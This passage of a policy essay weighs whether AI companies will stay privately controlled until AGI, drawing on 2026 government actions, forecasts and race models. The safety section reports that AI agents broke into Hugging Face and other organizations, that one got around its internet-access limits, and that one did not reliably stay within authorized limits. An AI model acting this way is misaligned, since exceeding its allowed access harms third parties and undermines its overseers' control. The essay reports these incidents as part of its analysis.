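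Other countries might also be close behind. Grogan notes that in early 2026 most of the leading open reasoning models came from Chinese institutions, and anyone could download them. Seizing an American company would not affect copies of those models.

A small lead could grow, though. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make ten years of progress in one year. If the leader automated its research three months before its nearest rival, it would make progress in those three months that would previously have taken 30. That result depends heavily on the tenfold figure. Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, and a shortage of chips could make the speed-up much smaller.

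Having several companies competing to build AGI might not reassure officials, who could see five companies with a decisive weapon as worse than one. Aschenbrenner points out that nobody keeps the government's nuclear power in check by letting private companies have their own arsenals.

A takeover also requires only that officials believe AGI is decisive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling AI chips, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but would never recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. The Cairo Review agrees that the comparison does harm and warns that it could become self-fulfilling. Heads of AI companies give officials another reason to take control of the technology whenever they call it a danger to civilization.

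### Whether the state needs to control development

Most of the US government's demands in 2026 concerned the use of models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the government asked for early access in the June executive order. Neither demand covered what Anthropic should train next. A government that can use the best model whenever it wants may not care much who built it.

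Aschenbrenner's own example of Boeing partly supports this. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers for the military, then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner, and private shareholders owned it throughout. But defense contractors are less independent than that history suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Trump told them to stop buying back shares and to limit their chief executives' pay. If AI companies came to resemble Boeing, their investors might keep their shares but lose some of the usual rights of owners.

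Use is also harder to separate from development with AGI than with bombers. An air force can inspect an aircraft and put its own pilots in it. Training shapes which orders a model obeys or refuses, and nobody can yet inspect a finished model well enough to be sure whom it would obey in a crisis. A general who depended on a model would have good reason to want a say in how the company trained it.

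The possibility of a coup is an even stronger motive. A chief executive who tried to seize power today would need the cooperation of thousands of employees, many of whom would refuse. Aschenbrenner argues that this protection would disappear once AI systems had taken over most of the employees' work. It is hard to imagine any government accepting a private citizen who could overthrow it, even if it can accept a powerful supplier.

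Even officials with this fear could respond without taking ownership of the company. They could put permanent inspectors inside it, or require approval from several outsiders for the most dangerous uses of its systems. The owners would keep their profits, but if the inspectors could also veto experiments, the company would no longer fully control its research.

### Whether rules can tighten fast enough

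Regulation can become much stricter in a day. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department, and the company's owners stayed in place. The response to Covid, which Aschenbrenner uses to show how drastically governments can act, also left the main vaccine makers in private hands. The US government paid for research, bought doses in advance and gave the manufacturers priority for supplies.

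Congress could take a similar approach to the theft of model weights. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them, which could give it better access to frontier models than the US government has. He suggests a law requiring companies to fix this vulnerability before they train more powerful models. The law would apply to every developer without changing who owns the companies.

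Aschenbrenner would probably reply that no company could comply. He thinks that keeping out a full-scale Chinese effort would take intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and guarded data centers. These measures would put government officials inside the company, even if Congress wrote the rule as an ordinary regulation.

Speed is another difficulty. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would have to report on the largest companies at least every six months. If AI research went ten times as fast, a company could make five years of progress at today's pace between reports. Aschenbrenner imagines a week in which safety tests on a new system give ambiguous results, a three-month delay might help, and intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A regulator with published criteria would have no good way to decide whether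 to delay, and the company might not be cleared to see the intelligence.

Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, make a related criticism of Amodei's November proposals. According to Common Dreams, they think regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

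A government project would have the same ambiguous test results, however, and Aschenbrenner isn't confident that it would handle them well. His example shows that someone with secret information may need the authority to make very quick decisions, but that person could have it without owning the company. Someone who told a developer every week what to train and when to stop would still be running its research, so this premise counts against the "arm's-length" half of the forecast more than the "private" half.

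### The China premise

Aschenbrenner expects China to launch a formidable AGI effort, and he thinks only a government project could beat it. As of early December 2026, the leading Chinese developers are not state companies. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing is further from formally nationalizing them than many American analysts assume. Beijing steers them in other ways. State-owned enterprises build large computing platforms, and China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, testing of models and national monitoring.

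Beijing has reasons to go no further. Its best developers depend on elite engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a takeover could drive all of these away. The Cairo Review lists five situations in which Beijing might consider harsher measures anyway:

- a developer becomes indispensable but resists the state's guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
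- American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies with other priorities;
- the state loses control of computing power, perhaps because developers train their models abroad.

Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any seizure. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in China's military industry, while Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA. By that measure, American AI companies have closer ties to their military than Chinese companies do.

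A fully state-run rival wouldn't necessarily force the United States to copy it. The Soviet Union owned all its aircraft factories throughout the Cold War, while the Pentagon kept buying from private companies. The R Street Institute sees competition with China as a reason to leave American companies alone. Amodei uses it to argue against a pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. So the same rivalry can justify a government project, light regulation or a refusal to pause. Officials who want to hurry because of it still have to judge whether companies or a government department would be quicker.

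The best version of the China premise is about theft. If Chinese spies can copy each new American model, faster work by American companies also speeds up China, so the usual argument for leaving those companies alone fails. This would be true even if every Chinese developer were privately owned.

The premise could also become true because people act on it. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. Some of their American counterparts think China has already effectively nationalized its developers. If the United States took over its leading companies, Beijing would have one more reason to take over its own, and each government could then cite the other as justification.

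### What happened in 2026

In March 2026 Sam Altman said that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. The technology journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might be an early dress rehearsal for nationalization. Three shocks followed. The table shows what officials did in the 90 days after each one and the highest level of control they reached.

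| Shock | Government response within 90 days | Highest level of control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Three more companies agreed to federal testing. Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for early access. An export order took two later Anthropic models off the market for up to 18 days. | Testing for most companies; in effect, licensing for two models |
| Break-ins by AI agents, public from July | Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records. Six companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump set up a task force. | Disclosure at most |
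| Developers' calls for a slowdown, from 12 September | The same accord and task force, and a meeting that set the accord's first deadlines. No new federal law by 4 December. | Disclosure at most, and voluntary |

The 90-day window for the last shock ends on 11 December, so that row could still change. The accord and the task force appear twice because both followed the break-ins as well as the developers' calls, and it is unclear which mattered more. The table omits California's lawsuit against OpenAI because the state sued about four months after the break-ins became public.

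The government's response did not grow with each shock. The strictest measure came in June, after the first shock, and lasted less than three weeks. Aschenbrenner had suggested that an AI system autonomously hacking critical systems might be one of the first demonstrations to terrify officials. The July attack was similar in kind, though its target was not a power grid or a hospital, and it led to a one-page promise and a committee.

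This is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because his argument also predicts mild responses before officials believe in AGI. Suppose someone thinks the forecast and the objection are equally likely to be right. They put the chance of a mild response to a shock short of AGI at 95% if the forecast is right and 80% if the objection is. One mild response should then raise their confidence in the forecast from 50% to only 54%. Three independent ones would raise it to 63%, but these three came within six months under one president, so they should raise it by less.

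Covid shows that a government's early response to a threat can be a poor guide to how it will act once the threat grows. Anyone judging the American government by its response in February 2020 would have concluded that it didn't take epidemics seriously. The 2026 shocks caused no known deaths, and officials who disliked one company could turn to another. Nobody knows how officials would react if a shock killed people and they had no other company to turn to.

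The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward direct control, some of which partly occurred in 2026. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, and the essay considers Mythos an early example. The second is a major development that officials learn about too late. The third is military dependence on these models, which had started to develop with Claude before the dispute. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, and nothing on that scale had happened by early December. In Congress, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review sees as contingency planning.

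### Calls for nationalization

Some people want to end private development without waiting for AGI. Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership on 30 October. Many readers thought he was proposing to bail out the companies' owners, so three days later he explained that he meant confiscation, in an article whose subtitle suggested giving the owners $20 and bus fare (Ackerman (2026), *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*).

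Ackerman agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, but he sees the companies' growing ties to the security agencies as part of the danger, while Aschenbrenner wants those agencies at the center of the project. A coalition for nationalization would therefore have trouble agreeing on who should run the companies afterwards.

Ackerman also attacks the kind of regulation the companies propose. He describes a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would let officials block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says this is the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, and that it contains none of the stronger measures in Amodei's essay. If the companies' influence keeps the rules weak, regulation can't easily tighten when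 it needs to, and one of the best replies to Aschenbrenner becomes much weaker.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a more conditional proposal. They argue that both companies began by promising to put humanity's interests first and then gave in to the usual market pressures. The government would take them over if they failed financially, which could happen with or without AGI. Fortune (2026) cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. But investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares in November, so the markets haven't rejected that company yet.

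Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half of each large A.I. company's stock (Sanders, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). The Volokh Conspiracy notes that he wants control as well as money. If the government voted those shares, private owners would no longer control the companies, and the forecast would be wrong. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for taking more than half.

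### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They had not yet released the full text, and it was unclear how much support they had, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). That covers AGI on most definitions, and it might cover some existing models, depending on how a court read "broad range".

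No person or entity could legally develop or deploy such a system. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

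A ban would leave the companies' owners and managers in place, and it would be a general rule, so at first it seems compatible with the forecast. But the forecast says that light regulation will last until private companies build AGI. If Congress prohibits AGI, light regulation ends before that happens. What follows depends on how well the ban works:

- If everyone obeys it, nobody builds AGI, and the companies continue as private makers of weaker systems.
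- If it works only in the United States, a foreign company or government may build AGI first.
- If an American company builds AGI secretly, AGI will be in private hands, but the company will be hiding from the law.
- If Congress exempts federal agencies, a government project becomes the only lawful way to build AGI in the United States. The summary does not say whether an agency counts as an "entity".

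None of these outcomes matches the forecast. An exemption for federal agencies would even produce the centralized project that Aschenbrenner predicted, although the bill's sponsors want no one to build superintelligence.

The forecast could still come true after the bill's temporary pause if the new agency wrote its rules and private companies then went back to work under them.

The ban is unlikely to become law soon. Wiblin thinks Congress would struggle to override a presidential veto of any strong AI bill unless concern rose above today's level. But the ban's supporters can point to public unease about AI. He reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These figures show wide support for some regulation, though they fall well short of support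 for a ban.

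## How the date of AGI changes the odds

A war, a bankruptcy or a hostile president is unlikely to end private control of AI in any given month, but much more likely to do so over 25 years. So the forecast depends on how likely private control is to end each year and how many years are left before AGI. People who agree about politics can still disagree about the forecast because they expect AGI at different times.

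### A simple model

A "takeover" here means anything that would make the forecast false, including officials deciding what research a company does while its shareholders keep their shares. Suppose the chance of a takeover is h every year. The chance of avoiding one is then 1 − h for a single year and (1 − h)^n for n years.

The second version of the model adds a jump in risk when officials recognize that AGI is close. The chance of a government takeover is only 2% a year, but 40% at the moment of recognition. The chance that frontier AI stays in private hands through n years and the moment of recognition is therefore 0.98^n × 0.6.

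| Years until AGI | No takeover, at 5% a year | No takeover, at 2% a year plus a 40% jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 58% |
| 6 | 74% | 53% |
| 24 | 29% | 37% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of a takeover, and the 40% is a guess about something that has never happened.

If AGI takes 24 years instead of two, the odds fall by 61 percentage points in the first version but by only 21 in the second. If AGI is two years away, nearly all the risk in the second version comes from the moment of recognition. Someone who expects AGI that soon should spend little time on the ordinary politics of AI and a lot on how officials would behave when frightened.

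The yearly chance probably isn't constant, because the progress that brings AGI closer also alarms officials. If the risk came only from three frightening demonstrations on the way to AGI, each with a 10% chance of causing a takeover, the companies would stay private with a probability of 73%, whether the demonstrations were spread over two years or 24. The actual risk presumably depends on both time and AI progress, since wars can break out regardless of AI progress but shocks like Claude Mythos Preview depend on it.

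The formula also treats every takeover as permanent, although the US government gave back the railroads and telephones soon after the First World War. If the companies spent an average of 20 years in private hands between takeovers, and each takeover lasted two years, they would be private about 91% of the time, so the chance of finding them private on a distant date would be about 91%, not 29%. But a takeover of AI companies might well last longer than the wartime ones. If officials took over because they feared AGI, they would be unlikely to return the companies just before it arrived.

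Someone who is unsure of the date should average the odds over the possible dates. If AGI is equally likely to take 2 or 24 years, the 5% version gives an average of about 60%. Using the midpoint of 13 years would give only 51%.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many volunteers, has two long-running questions about the date of AGI. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters was that a "weakly general" AI system would arrive on 3 September 2027. To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a mathematics exam for college applicants and learn to play an old video game. The range of likely dates started the month before, in September 2026, so some forecasters evidently thought such a system might already exist.

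About 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of 8 November 2030 for a "general" AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The bar for this question is much higher. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also meet other criteria, including one that involves assembling a complicated model car. A system that can do most office work could therefore still fail to qualify.

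On 20 June, the median Metaculus forecasts were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. Over the next four months or so, the general AI date moved more than two years earlier. With a 5% yearly chance of takeover, that shift alone raises the chance of continued private control from about 71% to 81%.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly further.

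An Automated Coder is not AGI, since a company might still need people to decide which experiments to run. But companies get protection from their staff's ability to leave, and an Automated Coder would weaken that protection.

### How much regulation would exist by then

The table compares these dates with the start dates of the main rules already adopted. It counts years from 4 December 2026, and the last row is a hypothetical late arrival.

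| Milestone | 5% a year | 2% plus jump | Main rules by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, September 2027 | 96% | 59% | Disclosure laws in California and New York; the EU's power to withdraw models; voluntary audits under the White House accord |
| Automated Coder, mid-2028 | 92% | 58% | The same, plus the first year of compulsory audits in Illinois and probably California's criteria for expert auditors |
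| General AI, November 2030 | 82% | 55% | The same, plus nearly three years of Illinois audits and California's register of auditors |
| AGI around 2050 | 29% | 37% | Impossible to predict |

If AGI arrived in September 2027, it would come before the first mandatory outside audit in the United States. President Trump's AI task force would have delivered its report less than seven months earlier.

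None of the American rules in the table gives an official the power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would, but even if it were put into effect quickly, it might come too late for the earliest AGI dates. If Congress passed a version of the bill in mid-2027 and the government licensed the first outside verifier a year later, the largest developers would not have to hire one until mid-2029. The secretary's power to issue stop orders could start sooner, since it doesn't depend on verifiers.

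The date also affects who would be president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so AGI in 2027 or 2028 would arrive while he is in office. By November 2030, his successor would have had nearly two years to keep or replace his administration's voluntary arrangements. Who is president may matter more than any of the start dates in the table.

### Why a fast arrival works both ways

A fast arrival helps the companies by leaving the government less time. A Cairo Review essay predicts that American control will grow in stages. Officials would first get better information about the companies, then set conditions on particular models, and finally connect the companies' work closely to the government's. In its forecast, outright nationalization would become a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis came. As of late 2026, the United States has reached the first stage and parts of the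 second. At that pace, AGI in 2027 could arrive well before the government had any plan for a takeover.

But a fast arrival would also be a bigger shock. If capability rises slowly, officials can get used to each new model and write rules for the next. After a sudden jump, they may face the whole problem within a few weeks with no experienced regulator to turn to, and a government takeover could look like their only strong option.

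To compare the two effects, we can split the jump in the model into the chance that officials recognize AGI in time and the chance that they then take over. Suppose that with a fast arrival, officials have a 40% chance of recognizing AGI in time and a 60% chance of then taking over, because they have few other tools. The combined risk is 24%. With a slow arrival, suppose the chance of recognizing it rises to 90%, but the chance of then taking over falls to 30% because a regulator can handle the problem. The combined risk is 27%. On these invented numbers the two effects nearly cancel, and most of the remaining difference comes from the ordinary yearly risk.

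If AGI arrives within about two years, the lack of time will probably protect private ownership more than the shock of its arrival threatens it. The government would need an act of Congress to buy or seize a developer, but it can issue an order like the one against Fable 5 by letter. So if AGI comes very early, shareholders could easily keep their ownership while the government issues a stream of urgent orders to one company.

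Whether a government project would start in time could also depend on the definition of AGI. A Metaculus question covers when, if ever, someone will launch a project toward AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects. In October, the median forecast from 91 forecasters was February 2028, about five months after the median for weakly general AI but almost three years before the median for general AI.

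### Surveys and markets on a takeover

There is no large, high-quality survey or betting market on whether AI companies will be nationalized. The most careful estimate comes from a three-hour workshop described in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered a system that makes AI research on algorithms ten times faster, which is close to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. They estimated how likely it is that a government-led project will build the first such system, if it is built in the United States by the end of 2035.

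To count as government-led, AI development must meet two conditions: the government decides when it starts and stops, and the government acquires the finished model. A law letting the president halt a training run would not count if the president never used it and the company kept control of the model. The average answer was 34%, with experts giving 40% and forecasters 28%. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%, and discussion barely changed their answers.

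The 34% breaks down into five routes:

- a government-led consortium of several laboratories (14%);
- a contract with one private company (9%);
- a government laboratory that does all the work (4%);
- nationalization of a company partway through (4%);
- a legal order compelling a company to build the system (3%).

Only 8 points of the 34% chance of government control come from nationalization or a government laboratory. Under the other routes, private shareholders could keep their companies, though officials would control the most important project. This suggests that the companies are more likely to lose their independence than to lose their private owners. The remaining 66% overstates the chance of arm's-length regulation, because it includes cases where the government gives a company many orders but doesn't control both development and the finished model.

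The organizers also showed participants 35 past American innovations, divided into five groups. The share that came from government-led projects ranged from 23% for earlier AI systems to 78% for megaprojects. An interactive tool that weighted the groups equally gave an estimate of 59%, much higher than the participants' own. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports that some participants thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to launch a successful project, partly because a tenfold speed-up in research wouldn't attract much attention.

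Metaculus forecasters are more confident that a company will build AGI first. In October, 129 of them gave an 87% chance that the first AGI will come from a group within a for-profit corporation. On a separate question, 97 gave a government project an 11% chance. In December 2024, 69 forecasters gave a nationalized organization a 12% chance, according to Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. The questions are worded differently, but the turmoil of 2026 seems to have had little effect on these estimates. The estimates are also mostly about who owns the laboratory, not who directs its research.

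Forecasters give higher odds on questions about a takeover by a fixed date. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers control of any American AI company or project before 2029. The estimate rose from 20% in November 2025 (82 forecasters) to 23% in June 2026 (111 forecasters).

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has a similar market that pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price implied a 37% chance on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). By June the implied chance was 40%, but Octagon AI (2026), an automated market tracker, reported that people had traded only 419 contracts. Each contract pays one dollar, so one person with a few hundred dollars might have moved the price considerably.

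On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* stood at 37% in November 2024, with 67 traders. It requires the government to have "direct managerial authority" over OpenAI or its main technologies before 2030. Another Manifold question, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, stood at 14% in April 2026, with hardly any trading. Its definition of control includes the power to override the company's leaders on the release of AI models. The June 2026 export order might have met a literal reading of that definition, although Anthropic's managers stayed in charge throughout.

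| Source | Event | Probability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | A government-led project is first to speed up AI research tenfold, if it happens in the US by 2035 | 34% | 11 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The first AGI comes from a government project | 11% | 97 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | The US controls any American AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | 111 |
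| Kalshi, June 2026 | The US takes operational control of any AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | Unknown; 419 contracts |

The 23% on Metaculus implies a yearly chance of about 10%, twice the invented figure in the first model. At 10% a year, the odds of no takeover would be about 81% after two years and 66% after four. Those odds are too pessimistic for a forecast about frontier AI, because the Metaculus question covers any AI company. The answer might be yes if the government briefly took over a bankrupt startup to protect the startup's military customers, even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained as independent as before.

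## Safety under private development and under state control

Private ownership may last until AGI even if it is not the safer arrangement. The main alternative is a centralized government project. Its supporters mostly worry that competing companies will cut corners on safety, while its opponents mostly worry about what a government could do with the only AGI in the country. The evidence comes from theory, the companies' behavior in 2026 and the government's record with nuclear technology.

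### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between zero and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by skimping on precautions.
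- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team scores c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

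Suppose there are five teams, µ and e are both 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All five start with safety at s = 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, or 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team keeps cutting safety until the two are equal. That happens at s = µ/(en), or 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. Two teams would stop at 0.5, and a team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety at all.

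The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, using the paper's formulas for three states of knowledge.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ. At µ = 5, the five teams in the worked example would take every precaution.

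A centralized project would remove the American rivals and so reduce the number of teams, n. A race with China would add a second team, probably with higher enmity, since governments tend to mind losing to each other more than companies do. Going from five teams at e = 0.5 to two teams at e = 1 cuts the risk from 60% to 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, and hardly at all if everyone does. The comparison is rough because Chinese developers are already in today's race, and the model assigns every pair of rivals the same enmity. But it suggests that most of the benefit of merging the American companies depends on what China does next. Other countries could matter too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, though few were near the frontier.

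### Whether rivals would stop in time

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions only once, so the model can't show whether rivals would stop partway. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that decide at every moment whether to keep developing the technology. A company continues as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If another month of work carries a 2% chance of disaster, a monopolist whose profits would rise by 1% stops, but a company with a close rival might continue because it would gain 3% by also winning the rival's customers. Under the paper's assumptions, competing companies always develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

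If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profits. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain. The same thing happens when each company strongly suspects that its rival will never stop.

The two papers appear to disagree about information because they cover different kinds. A team can be tempted to neglect safety if it knows how capable a rival is, but it can stop more safely if it knows that a rival has stopped. American transparency laws mostly provide information about capabilities. California's, for example, doesn't require a company to say when it postpones a training run.

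People seem to behave much as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. They chose the unsafe option partly because they feared falling behind and partly in response to their opponent's behavior. Their attitudes to risk alone could not explain these choices. The experiment was a game, and the participants were not running AI companies.

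The case for a single project depends on the same uncertainty about China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines both sides. Pooling American computing power could increase the lead over China and give the project time to slow down later. But Beijing might respond by pooling its own, and it would be politically hard to pause a project founded to beat China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a government misjudges its own interests when it expects to gain from racing no matter what its opponent does.

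### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' safety record in 2026 was poor. The best-known incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organizations during tests the company had set up wrongly. In September the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got around limits on its internet access.

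| Incident | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and published a technical report on 26 August. |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the first breach. |
| An OpenAI agent gets around internet limits, 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September. |

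Disclosure got faster, though in the Hugging Face case the victim went public before the developer knew its agents were responsible. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

Anthropic had already weakened its most important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. The leader in the 2013 model behaves similarly when everyone knows everyone's capability, taking precautions in proportion to its lead and none if it has no lead.

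The companies still paused several times. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. In September it paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. By November, however, OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

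Anthropic's longest delay was for Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't ready by January.

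Tech Trenches, a skeptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

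These pauses are evidence that companies can restrain themselves. Anthropic delayed its next model when no developer had a large lead, which is more than its weakened policy required. But most of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Not all competitors slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. A company that pauses alone may therefore make its own model somewhat safer without slowing the industry much.

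Amodei has not claimed that self-restraint is enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and argues that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. The government responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord and a task force, so it is far from obvious that officials running a state project would have paused sooner.

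### Keeping the model weights safe

Security is the best practical argument for state control. RAND grades AI developers' security on five levels, and according to Belfield no company had reached the third by 2024. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but would need much stronger protection against a capable foreign state. The companies have improved since then. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on separate computers with tightly restricted access. Diario TI reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which is encouraging, although the number was high.

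A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But Forethought lists several reasons why the security gain might be smaller than it looks. One large project would be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it employed more people in more buildings than all the companies combined, it would also have more weak points.

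The government's record of keeping secrets is mixed. Los Alamos was one of the most closely guarded laboratories in the world, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. Within weeks other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A state project might keep out foreign hackers better than Anthropic can, but its own staff would still know its secrets.

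The government could also give companies much of this protection without owning them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, or require companies to meet a high standard at their own expense. That would place some officials inside the companies but leave research decisions to the companies.

### Safety work inside companies and governments

Competition can improve safety as well as erode it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he founded Anthropic on the hope of a "race to the top". His second essay describes how this works in recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies usually become much more interested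 in the practice. Competitors also have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, and a company can publish a safety technique that all the others then use.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead this other race, and so encourages competitors to do both. The newsletter considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. There is also a limit to what customers can reward. They will notice if a model refuses harmless requests or deletes their files, but they have no way to judge whether it would deceive its developers during an experiment they never hear about.

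A government project wouldn't need to please customers, so it could spend much more on safety before using a model. Whether it would do so depends on its design. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralized project:

- reporting rules that bring dangerous results to leaders quickly, with protected ways for staff to dissent;
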